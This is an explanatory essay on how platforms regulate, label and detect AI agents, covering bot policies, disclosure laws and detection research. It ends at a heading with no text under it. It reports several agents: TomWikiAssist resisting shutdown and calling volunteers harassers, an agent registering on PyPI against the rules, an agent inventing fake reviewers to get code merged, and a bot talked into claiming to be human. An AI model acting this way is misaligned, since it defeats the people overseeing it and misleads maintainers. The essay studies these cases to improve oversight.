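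Bots are also hard to define. Wikipedia's policy treats software as a bot if it needs no further human decisions after launch, and as assisted editing if the user makes each decision. Many agents fall between the two because their owners set a goal, approve a few steps and glance at the result afterward. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group can classify ambiguous cases, but on a site with no such panel the operator would have to guess.

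A trial also reveals less about an agent than about a script. A script that corrects a hundred links properly will probably treat the next hundred the same way, because the code is the same. An agent may respond differently to a new article or to another editor's message, and its operator can replace the model or change its instructions while the account looks exactly as before. During the TomWikiAssist affair, an editor silenced the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude. When another editor tried the string again days later, it had no effect, and the agent's public code history showed that the operator had changed the code in between. Approval of such an agent would need to lapse, or at least come up for review, when the operator makes such a change.

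Wikipedia also generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar, because a script can't foresee every exception. But people use agents for tasks that need some judgement. Unless the community makes an exception, the policy would allow an unsupervised agent to do only jobs that a script could do.

Unlike a malfunctioning script, an AI agent can argue with the volunteers who try to stop it and cite conduct policy against them. Wikipedia advises operators not to use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot, so that people with complaints reach a person. TomWikiAssist, however, answered at length on its own talk page. After the second attempt to shut it down, it accused an editor of incivility and harassment, and described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. It asked uninvolved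 editors to take up the complaint because it was blocked from filing one. Editors then withdrew its access to the talk page as well.

X requires bots to use its official API and permanently suspends accounts that automate a browser. It may have good reasons for this, since API traffic is easier to limit and trace, but the rule excludes the most common design for a general-purpose agent, which works through a browser so that it can use sites built for people. The operator of such an agent can't make it compliant by labeling it.

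Rules about an operator's duties seem likely to stay useful longer than rules about how the software behaves. A duty to answer messages and repair damage applies equally to someone running a script or an agent, but a limit on edits per minute may soon be outdated for both.

### How well platforms enforce these rules

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame tested enforcement in 2024. They read the bot policies of eight social platforms (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, LinkedIn, Mastodon, Reddit, TikTok and X), then used a browser-automation program to run an account on each and publish a harmless test post. They succeeded on all eight. Meta's three platforms were the hardest, suspending the researchers' accounts three times before the fourth attempt worked. TikTok's CAPTCHAs slowed them somewhat, while Reddit, Mastodon and X gave them almost no trouble.

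The study showed that a bot could get onto a platform, but there were too few attempts on each one to calculate success rates from the failures at Meta and the successes elsewhere. The posts were also harmless, and a platform might reasonably focus on accounts that cause complaints. The results are also out of date, because Reddit has since introduced its labels and human checks, and publicly available bot software has improved enormously.

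Later evidence is less systematic. A University of Zurich experiment, published in April 2025, showed that undisclosed AI accounts could take part in Reddit discussions long enough to change people's minds. Social Media Today reports that the bots were more persuasive than human users, and that the people they had argued with were angry to learn about it afterwards. The study was designed to measure persuasion rather than test enforcement, so it can't be used to work out how many undisclosed bots Reddit misses.

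Reddit reports about 100,000 removals a day, according to Help Net Security. This shows that Reddit acts against bots on a large scale, but an audit would also need an estimate of how many remained. A higher figure next year could mean better enforcement or more bots. A useful audit would involve registering a known number of accounts, some labelled and some not, giving them comparable harmless tasks and recording how long each lasted. It would also show whether labelled bots last longer than hidden ones, which matters to an operator deciding whether to label a bot.

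### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Individual software projects can fill some of the gaps in a host's account rule because they decide which code to accept. In *please document bot account policy*, mattdm asked Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers help build, to publish its existing rule for bots. The rule allows bot accounts if a wiki page explains what the bot does and gives contact details for the humans who run it. Fedora's release staff can disable a bot that causes immediate problems. The rule is close to GitHub's rule on machine accounts, except that the contact details are public.

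Projects have since written separate rules for AI-assisted code, and they differ widely. Gentoo, another Linux system, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with the help of AI language tools. Fedora chose in October 2025 to allow them if the contributor takes full responsibility and discloses substantial use of AI. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in early 2026 that lets contributors use any tool but requires them to review the output before asking anyone else to, and bars agents from acting in the project's spaces without human approval. Matplotlib took a similar position when Shambaugh turned away MJ Rathbun's pull request.

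These rules apply to the contribution, so they also cover an agent that works through its owner's personal account, a case GitHub's machine-account rule doesn't address. They also protect maintainers' time. An agent's operator can generate a plausible patch with very little effort, but a maintainer may need an hour to find out that it is wrong. LLVM's requirement makes the person who sent the patch check it first.

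Gentoo's ban is the simplest rule to state but probably the hardest to enforce, because a carefully edited patch may show no sign of the tool that helped write it. Fedora and LLVM can enforce part of their rules during ordinary review, by asking contributors to explain their changes and turning away those who can't. This works well against people who paste in code they don't understand, but less well against agents, which can usually explain their own patches and will keep answering a maintainer's questions.

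## Requiring agents to disclose themselves

X and Wikipedia require people who run automated accounts to disclose them. The European Union, California and a growing number of other American states legally require disclosure in some settings, though lawmakers mostly had chatbots in mind. How much these laws help a platform depends on who must make the disclosure, what it must include and who receives it.

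### Whom an agent could inform

A platform needs to know at sign-up that software will use the account and whom to contact about it. The operator can usually supply this, but even an honest operator can't if the form has nowhere to declare an agent. An operator also can't declare an account that the agent opened on its own initiative. Only the agent could do so, so the duty would have to fall on the company that built the agent.

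People who deal with an agent need to know that it is one when they read its message. A maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger may want to know that software wrote it, but needs the operator's name less. The agent's maker can program it to add a disclosure to each message, or the platform can show a label beside the account name.

An investigator needs names and records only after something has gone wrong, so the operator can stay pseudonymous in public until then. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for this purpose, run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. The agents would attach the company's digital certificate to everything they did in its name, and an investigator could trace the certificate to the owners.

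*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents identities of their own. The rest let agents use employees' logins or access keys that several programs share. Such an organisation could honestly disclose that it runs agents and still be unable to work out which one sent a particular message.

### California's bot law

California became the first American state to require people to disclose some bots when its 2018 law took effect in July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law by using a bot with intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of a message and thereby encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

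These conditions exclude most of a code host's concerns. If a developer has thirty-nine fake accounts praise her free library, she deceives other users, but she isn't selling anything or seeking votes. Opening a free account doesn't meet the conditions either. The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). A personal account that its owner's agent uses only occasionally probably falls outside that definition.

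Platforms have no duties under the law. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to let users report bots, investigate each report within 72 hours and send details to the state's attorney general. Epiq, a legal services company, reports that legislators dropped these provisions, which would have burdened platforms and been hard to monitor.

In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson tried to widen the law with AB 410. Under amendments proposed by a committee, anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed itself at first contact and answered truthfully when asked whether it was human. The purpose of the conversation would no longer have mattered. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The California Legislature's record for *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows that the bill passed the Assembly but a committee shelved it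 on August 29, 2025. Even with these amendments, the bill concerned communication with people, so an agent could have filled in a registration form without disclosing itself and waited to do so until it first wrote to someone.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rules are broader and put the main duty on a different party, the provider of the AI system. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Act defines the provider as whoever puts the finished system on the market, or into service, under its own name. That may be Anthropic or OpenAI, a small company that builds an agent on one of their models, or an operator that builds one for its own use.

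The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, apply this to agents. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it acts for. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people should build it to disclose itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The systems covered include coding agents and social media bots. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will presumably start from them.

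The disclosure duty probably doesn't cover opening an account, because it concerns exchanges with natural persons and at most registries only software reads the sign-up form. It might apply on a site such as Wikipedia, where volunteers read each bot operator's application. Once the account exists, an agent that sends a maintainer a pull request and answers questions about it is interacting with a person and must disclose itself.

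Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026, to comply. But the Commission exempts source code, along with web requests and browser actions that nobody is meant to see. An agent could therefore register on PyPI and upload a package without European law ever requiring it to disclose itself. The disclosure duty does address agents that write to real people, as the one in the GitHub incident did.

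Operators have narrower duties. A company that uses an agent to publish articles on matters of public interest must label them unless a human has reviewed them and someone takes editorial responsibility. A private individual who runs an agent as a hobby has no such duty. Platforms that only carry other people's content aren't bound either, although the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve labels and help people recognise AI content.

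The agent has to inform each new person by their first interaction, and a notice in the terms of service or an invisible mark isn't enough. On a forum, the obvious solution is a visible label on the account, but the platform controls labels and doesn't have to offer them. Without a label, the agent has to put the disclosure in its username or its messages.

### Newer American laws and bills

Maine's law, in force since September 2025, requires disclosure from anyone who uses a bot in trade with a consumer, if a reasonable consumer might take it for a human. Utah's law requires disclosure in ordinary consumer dealings only when the consumer clearly asks, but has a stricter rule for regulated professions such as law and medicine. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes both as laws on general consumer chatbots. An agent that registers for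 a service, by contrast, acts for the customer rather than the business.

Legislators have recently paid more attention to companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Twelve states had passed laws on them by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and most of the others take effect in 2027. The law firm ZwillGen notes that most of the twelve require disclosure only if a reasonable person would be misled, while Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington require it regardless. These laws have little to do with agents that publish code.

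Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that California has added a law that, from 2027, will require large businesses to disclose AI chatbots. This law too seems to concern companies that use AI to talk to customers.

The proposal closest to a platform's problem is the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a federal bill that Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced on July 23, 2026. It would forbid anyone to deploy a stealth bot in a way likely to damage or burden a website. It would also forbid them to intentionally disguise a bot "to appear as a human user" in connection with a generative AI service. An operator who told an agent to pose as a person on a sign-up form might well violate the second prohibition. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in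 late September. It will lapse in January if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents, as CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports. A registry could help a platform identify agents whose operators want them recognized, but an unregistered agent could still pose as a person.

| Law or bill | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | Does it cover opening an account? |
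|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 law | The person using the bot | Intent to deceive, for a sale or a vote | Not ordinarily |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider, through the system's design | Direct interaction with a person | Probably not, if only software reads the form |
| Maine | Anyone using a bot in consumer trade | A consumer might think it is human | No |
| Utah, ordinary consumer dealings | The business deploying the AI | A clear question from a consumer | No |
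| State companion-chatbot laws | The company offering the chatbot | Conversation with a user | No |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (bill) | Anyone who disguises a bot | Intentional disguise as a human user | Possibly |

California's law and the federal bill's ban on disguise both depend on what a person meant to do, which makes them hard to apply to agents that act on their own initiative. Nobody intended the agent in the PyPI test to join the registry, let alone deceive anyone there. Article 50 avoids this difficulty because the provider's duty concerns how it built the system. For an agent that misbehaves without instructions, a design duty is more useful than a ban on deliberate deception.

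No regulator appears to have announced a penalty for an undisclosed agent under any of these laws by early December 2026. In Europe, the powers are only four months old. They allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Anyone who thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to the national authority.

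California's law is much older. Passed in 2018, it gives private citizens no right to sue, although Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggested that plaintiffs might try the state's unfair competition law. AB 410 would have given prosecutors explicit authority to enforce the rule. Newer laws have stronger penalties, up to $15,000 a day in New York, and California and Oregon let injured users of companion chatbots sue. Neither provision would do much to help an open-source maintainer who discovers that a contributor is an agent.

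### Whether only honest agents would comply

The usual objection to a disclosure duty is that it burdens the wrong people. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Operators who intend harm will not disclose their agents.
2. A platform can't tell which silent accounts belong to agents.
3. A duty to disclose therefore changes the behaviour of honest operators only.
4. Disclosure costs honest operators something, such as trust or access.
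5. The duty therefore leaves honest operators worse off and does nothing about harmful ones.

Supporters of disclosure largely accept that bad actors probably won't disclose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, concedes this but argues that disclosures by everyone else would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. This argument is weak, because people who get used to labels may become less suspicious of accounts without one.

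The first step is still too narrow, because an agent can cause trouble without a malicious operator. MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist both admitted to being AI agents, which helped volunteers apply their rules. Requiring disclosure can therefore be useful against agents whose operators are careless, inattentive or overconfident, and such operators may far outnumber criminals.

Providers can also make commercial agents add "AI agent" to every message by default. An operator would then have to deliberately hide the label, and most won't bother. This works best when ordinary software adds the label and the model can't control it. The committee's analysis describes a Bland AI customer service bot that was instructed to disclose itself, but that a tester easily persuaded to claim to be human in a mock call for a dermatology office.

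The 2026 incidents suggest that instructions alone would be even less reliable once an agent is committed to a task. Mythos 5 registered on PyPI despite the rule that a human must do so, and reminders about the permitted scope lost much of their effect within a few steps. A model that invents independent reviewers to get its code accepted may well leave out a disclosure label, because the label would expose them.

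Software that adds labels automatically would be more reliable, but it covers only the tools it was built for. An agent with a general web browser and a command line can find a mailbox, register under a new name and write to people without using the provider's messaging tool. The provider would have to control the browser as well, and distinguish a form that creates a public profile from one that books a table. Operators who run open models on their own machines can remove the label. Automatic labelling is therefore likely to cover most ordinary agents but miss some of the most troublesome ones.

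The second step of the objection is also too strong. Platforms can't find every silent agent, but they find some through complaints, mistakes in the agent's behaviour or an investigation into something else. If disclosure is compulsory, failing to disclose is enough to justify removal, just as being automated is under a ban. This helps most against a group of accounts that have posted only polite support for one another. A platform can require disclosure in its own terms without waiting for a law.

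The threat of a penalty will influence operators only if agents that disclose themselves are treated better than those caught hiding. On Wikipedia, TomWikiAssist, which disclosed itself, fared no better than the undeclared HermeneuticMind, so an operator who doesn't apply for approval has little reason to disclose an agent.

The third step overlooks that honest disclosures make harmful agents easier to find. Suppose people run 9,000 of a platform's 10,000 new accounts, harmless agents run 900 and harmful agents run 100. The platform's detector flags 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. If no agents disclose themselves, it flags 810 harmless agents, 90 harmful ones and 90 people, so only one flagged account in eleven belongs to a harmful agent. If all the harmless agents disclose themselves and the platform sets them aside, the detector flags only the 90 harmful agents and 90 people.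 Half of the flagged accounts then belong to harmful agents, and moderators have 180 accounts to examine instead of 990.

These numbers are invented, and real compliance would be partial. If only half of the harmless agents declared themselves, the harmful share of flagged accounts would be about 15%. Some harmful agents would also declare themselves to avoid the search, so platforms would still need to supervise declared agents. But the example shows how a duty that only honest operators obey can still make dishonest ones easier to find. The detector wrongly flags the same 90 people in each case, but their share of flagged accounts rises from a small minority to half. A moderator who assumes that every flagged account is an agent evading the duty would treat those people badly.

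Only the objection's fourth step remains, the disadvantage to honest operators. That disadvantage depends partly on how people react to labels, which researchers have tested.

### What labels do to the people who see them

Readers can't be expected to identify bots without labels. The California committee cites an experiment in which most of the 1,000 participants could not tell human social media posts from a bot's.

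Disclosure can greatly reduce sales for an agent's operator. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose themselves sold as well as proficient workers. When the chatbot disclosed itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. The study covered only sales calls using the technology of the time, and customers who have since grown used to AI may react less strongly, but the result explains why a business might prefer not to disclose its agents.

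Labels seem to have much less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI expert had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

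The two results are compatible. Someone may hang up on a machine because they don't want to deal with one, but find a written argument just as convincing whoever wrote it. Labels will probably do little to protect users from persuasive AI text. Neither experiment tested how labels affect fake consensus. A maintainer who saw that five supportive reviewers were all agents might discount their agreement even while finding each comment sensible.

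*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than those who did not. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. Operators therefore have a reason to disclose their agents if they expect to be found out, and a reason not to otherwise. A platform can offset the loss of trust by giving declared agents a benefit, such as fewer bot checks.

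### Compelled labels and free speech

In the United States, a law that makes people label their messages also faces a constitutional objection, because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed AB 410 on this ground. It accepted that a state might target deceptive or malicious bots, but said that requiring a label on every bot served no significant interest. It argued that people can speak through a chatbot, since humans write the program and sometimes every answer it gives.

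The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that this describes older bots better than modern ones. A script that posts prepared answers conveys its author's words, but nobody chooses the sentences that a language model produces. The committee relied on a 2024 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology makes outputs depend less directly on human choices. Barrett wrote only for herself, so her suggestion is not settled law.

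The committee's other argument seems stronger. A disclosure rule lets a bot say anything as long as it also says it is a bot, and courts often uphold such rules because they restrict speech less than a ban would. The committee admitted that some cases would remain difficult, such as when a small group carefully shapes a model's output to express the group's views. It proposed exempting bots under human oversight and those that nobody could reasonably mistake for a person.

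Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed AB 410 partly to protect anonymity. It argued that whistleblowers and people with unpopular opinions rely on aliases, and that some will eventually use bots to publish safely. Brown similarly argues, about the federal bill, that journalists, security researchers and people studying discrimination all use automated tools that would be less useful if they had to disclose that they are automated.

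An agent can label itself an "AI agent" without identifying anyone. Under the European guidelines, it should also name the person it acts for, which could expose a source or a dissident. A platform can keep that name private and release it only in an investigation.

People who don't use bots may suffer more from enforcement. Suppose a pseudonymous user criticises a powerful company, and the company's supporters report the account as an undisclosed agent. Proving that one isn't a bot is hard, and the quickest proof may be a passport or a video call, which would end the user's anonymity. The 72-hour investigations in California's original 2018 bill would have pressured platforms to demand such proof, or remove the account to avoid the trouble. People who write in a second language or with assistive software might face the accusation more often.

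These risks depend less on the duty to disclose than on how suspected violators are treated. A law can place the duty on providers and commercial operators, who are easier to find than individual users. A platform can require more than a complaint before it acts, hear appeals, and accept evidence that doesn't reveal the user's name. The constitutional objection doesn't prevent a private platform from adopting its own labeling rule, because the First Amendment restrains the government. For the same reason, a user whom the platform wrongly calls a bot may have no constitutional claim against it.

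## Detecting agents that do not disclose themselves

A platform needs a detector to find undisclosed agents. Most detectors score each visitor, and the platform flags everyone above some threshold as probable software. A lower threshold catches more agents but also wrongly flags more people. A detection rate therefore means little without the rate of false flags, which some published tests leave out.

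### Puzzles for automated clients

A CAPTCHA depends on a task that people find easy and software can't do. Once software can do the task, designers have to find another, which is why they moved from distorted letters to picture grids and then to sliders and jigsaws.

In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested agents on 20 kinds of modern CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3% on average, and every model scored far lower. By November, according to Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that, if a site allows retries, a model with a 60% success rate will get through within three attempts more than 90% of the time. Models in that study still struggled with six hard kinds of puzzle.

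*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have largely solved conventional CAPTCHAs. It introduces 125 new puzzles that require spatial reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of them, while people solved 94.1% and took 33 seconds on average. The people were three of the researchers, so ordinary visitors may do worse. The gap may not last, because a program that generates endless puzzles can also be used to train agents. Training on such puzzles raised a small open model's score from 1.6% to 33.1%.

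Another new design, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, looked much stronger in early 2026. People solved 98.8% of its puzzles, while the best model solved 5.9%. But Ding and colleagues point out that several of the puzzles rely on animation or timed clicks, which screenshots can't convey. The low score may partly reflect how agents view a page, not just how well the models reason.

A site can also check how a visitor solved the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of puzzles on uncluttered pages. Eight of the ten kinds of puzzle could also be set to require plausible clicks and drags. With that requirement, Opus 4.6's success rate on those eight fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates are out of date, but the size of the drop suggests that a site can learn more from how a visitor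 solves a puzzle than from the answer.

Solving a puzzle is no longer good evidence that a user is human. But puzzles still block some agents, as they sometimes did in the 2026 tests, and they slow mass registration.

### Network and device signals

Before a visitor does anything on a page, the platform sees their network address, how their software sets up an encrypted connection, and the headers, which are lines of technical description sent with each request. A script on the page can then read the screen size, fonts, processor and similar details, which together make up a browser fingerprint.

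These signals work well against simple scripts, which often identify themselves as browsers but don't connect the way browsers do. They work less well against an agent that drives a real browser on its owner's laptop, because the agent shares the owner's IP address and much of the owner's browser fingerprint.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded six agents, 30 people and three conventional web crawlers on a purpose-built website, and trained a classifier to identify the visitor. It was right 77% of the time using encrypted connection details and 82% using headers. Many of the errors confused one agent with another, because the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI connected in almost identical ways. The classifier was better at identifying people, with an F1 score of 0.97 from connection details and 0.95 from headers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises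 both misses and false flags. For a platform that only needs to tell software from people, these signals are therefore more useful than the overall accuracy suggests.

Part of this success may come from recognising particular machines. When Kang and colleagues removed details that might reveal where the traffic came from, the score for people fell to 0.84 on connection details but hardly changed on headers. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) raised a similar concern about their own experiment in *FP-Agent*, which compared seven agents with 56 students. No student shared a browser fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers, so other people's fingerprints might still match an agent's. Three of the agents shared fingerprints with one another, which limited the F1 score for browser fingerprints to 0.82.

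Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's free bot controls on the seven agents. Six completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its public directory of verified bots, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself. If so, the controls blocked an agent that disclosed itself and failed to detect the other six.

### Timing and interaction patterns

People type unevenly, move the pointer in curves and scroll in long, irregular sweeps. Agents tested in 2026 often filled in a whole field at once, or clicked a button without first moving the pointer towards it. Wang and colleagues recorded about 1,000 sessions from each agent as it booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. Their classifier used behaviour alone to distinguish the agents from student users, and from one another, almost perfectly. Kang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with similar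 signals. But the timing of page requests identified people poorly, with an F1 score of 0.54.

These results depend heavily on whether the classifier was trained on the same task. When Wang and colleagues trained theirs on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score fell as low as 0.63 with behaviour alone but stayed above 0.93 with browser fingerprints added. They did not design it to recognise agents missing from its training data, so its near-perfect score doesn't apply to new agents. The classifier also needed about three minutes of behaviour, or one minute with fingerprints added, before its accuracy levelled off, and some people complete a sign-up form faster than that.

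Older detectors have a different problem, because they were designed to classify every visitor as either a human or a bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors and found that three of them classified between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. After they added "agent" as a third category, the detectors identified every agent. But all 1,025 agent sessions came from Claude using one browser-automation tool. The humans were solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read pages, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell the tasks apart.

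Choudhary and colleagues thought their signal would be hard to disguise. However, in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues built an agent designed to conceal itself, and it passed 89% of page-access tests, although the timing between actions remained a useful signal. Laboratory detection rates may therefore not hold against a determined operator.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five commercial services on tasks that included a sign-up form. The services caught between 33% and 87% of automated sessions, and those that used both behaviour and device signals did better than those that relied mainly on the device. Only a third of the sessions came from AI agents, and the rest came from older kinds of automation. Roundtable sells the service that scored highest, and the benchmark did not measure how often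 any of the five wrongly flagged a person.

### Writing style

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a bot detector that runs AI-text detectors over everything a social media account has posted. It combines summaries of the scores, such as their average and spread, with evidence of how the account behaves. Using many posts makes sense because a single short post provides little evidence, but the method can't help at sign-up, when an account has posted nothing.

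Style is also becoming a weaker clue to who runs an account, because many people now draft or translate with a model and post the result themselves. Wikipedia's volunteers correctly suspected TomWikiAssist because of its prose, but a person pasting a chatbot's answer could have posted the same prose. Much of what accounts contribute to a code host is code, and projects such as Fedora allow people to write it with AI.

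*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests overstate how well bot detectors work because the tests compare bots with randomly chosen users. A harder and fairer comparison would use people who post as often as bots do. The paper also recommends training a detector on older data and testing it on newer data, since detectors often fail as bots change their personas.

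### Links between accounts

A platform can also look for signs that one person or program controls several accounts, such as sign-ins from the same device or activity at the same moments. These signs matter most where accounts vouch for one another, as the fake reviewers did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, recommends in *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) that an approval never count if the reviewer's device matches the author's.

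This approach doesn't require the platform to decide whether AI is involved, so it could also expose a developer who runs forty accounts by hand.

A shared device doesn't prove a shared owner. Siblings may use one laptop, and a school may have one computer for thirty pupils. Some agents run on their provider's machines, so accounts belonging to different customers can appear to share a device. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, about 97% of Manus sessions had the same browser fingerprint. A platform that linked accounts by fingerprint alone might mistake a thousand Manus customers for one person. A match is stronger evidence when the accounts also endorse each other within minutes. Even then, ignoring the endorsement is safer than closing both accounts, because it does little harm if the owners are two honest siblings.

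### How many flags are right

Suppose 1% of 100,000 new accounts belong to undisclosed agents and the rest to people. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people will flag 950 of the 1,000 agents and 1,980 of the 99,000 people. Only about a third of its 2,930 flags are correct, although the detector seems accurate.

The proportion of flags that are correct depends on how common agents are. If *p* is agents' share of sign-ups, that proportion is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). The table shows it for the same detector at different values of *p*.

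| Undisclosed agents among sign-ups | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 1,900 | 71% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 30% | 28,500 | 1,400 | 95% |

When agents make up about 2% of sign-ups, half of the flagged accounts are agents. An automatic ban on flagged accounts would shut out between 1,400 and 2,000 people in every row, while the number of agents it stops would vary much more. If 1% of sign-ups are agents, the ban would turn away two people for each agent.

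If 1% of accounts are agents and 95% of flags are to be right, the detector can wrongly flag only about 50 of the 99,000 people, or one in 2,000. None of the experiments above could show that a detector is this accurate. By ordinary statistical reasoning, a detector that makes no mistakes on 56 people may still wrongly flag about 5% of people in general. With 30 people, as in the study by Kang and colleagues, the figure is nearly 10%.

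Laboratory tests also include a much higher proportion of agents than a platform is likely to see. When Choudhary and colleagues tested one version of their detector, 99.4% of the sessions it flagged as agents were agents, but agents made up a third of all test sessions. If agents made up 1% of sessions and the error rates stayed the same, about 77% of the flags would be correct.

An extra check does less damage than a ban, but its value depends on how well it separates people from agents. Suppose the platform gives each flagged visitor one of the spatial puzzles that Ding and colleagues designed, and both groups perform as they did in their study. About 117 people would fail, whereas a ban would exclude all 1,980 people who were flagged. But only 246 of the 950 flagged agents would fail, and the other 704 would get accounts. The platform might do better with a measure that works whether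 or not the flag is right, such as a delay before a new account's first package becomes available.

Platforms don't know what share of accounts are run by agents, and that share can change within hours. When a registry suddenly receives hundreds of similar sign-ups, a flag on one of them is more likely to be right than the same flag on a quiet day. A platform could reasonably apply stricter measures during such a burst and relax them afterwards. A permanent ban based only on a detector's score is hard to justify unless agents are very common or the detector is far more accurate than any demonstrated so far.

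### Harmless agents that look like attackers

Even a correct flag shows only that software is acting. Choudhary and colleagues describe their signal as "a browser-automation artifact, not evidence of agent reasoning". The signal comes from the tool that operates the browser and would be the same whatever the operator wanted.

Suppose a programmer who can't use a mouse asks an agent to open an account and publish a library, and an attacker uses the same agent to open an account and publish malware. The agent fills in the form the same way both times, and a perfect agent detector flags both accounts. If the platform bans both, it stops one attack but denies the programmer a tool that may have made the site usable.

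Harmful agents may be a small minority of flagged accounts. If a tenth of the undisclosed agents in the 1% example are harmful and the detector finds them as easily as the others, 95 of the 2,930 flags, about 3%, are for harmful agents. That share would rise if harmless agents disclosed themselves, or if the platform waited for evidence of harm before acting, such as malicious code in a package or accounts that praise one another. The detector's score can then help a moderator decide what to examine first.

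### Who bears the cost

Fingerprinting affects every visitor, including those the platform never flags, because the details that distinguish a person from software also distinguish people from each other. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the 56 students produced 57 different browser fingerprints. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 people, which found that a user loses 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session. A site that lets people register under a pseudonym may therefore hold records that could link the pseudonym to the person's activity elsewhere.

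A platform can limit the risk to privacy by collecting signals only at sign-up and at risky moments, and by deleting the raw measurements once it has a score. But it can't link accounts that open months apart unless it keeps some data to compare. Detecting fake personas therefore requires storing more data than scoring a single visit does, which increases the risk to privacy.

False flags are also unevenly distributed. Even if the overall rate is 2%, the same people may be flagged repeatedly because of how they connect or use a computer. Tor users share a limited set of network addresses, so one person's abuse can make the others look suspicious. WorkOS reports that GitHub showed a CAPTCHA to the agent in the UK test when it tried to register through Tor. A journalist or dissident who uses Tor for protection may well be shown one too. Offices, universities and mobile networks also put many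 people behind one address.

Assistive tools could also make a person look like an agent to a detector. Someone who controls a computer by voice or keyboard may press a button without moving a pointer, and dictation software may enter a whole sentence at once. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured how often detectors flag people who use such tools. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their undergraduates don't represent the full range of human behaviour. Until someone tests detectors on disabled users, we can't infer from a low average rate of false flags that the rate is low for them. A visual puzzle is also a poor second check for a blind person flagged by mistake.

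### Layered signals and appeals

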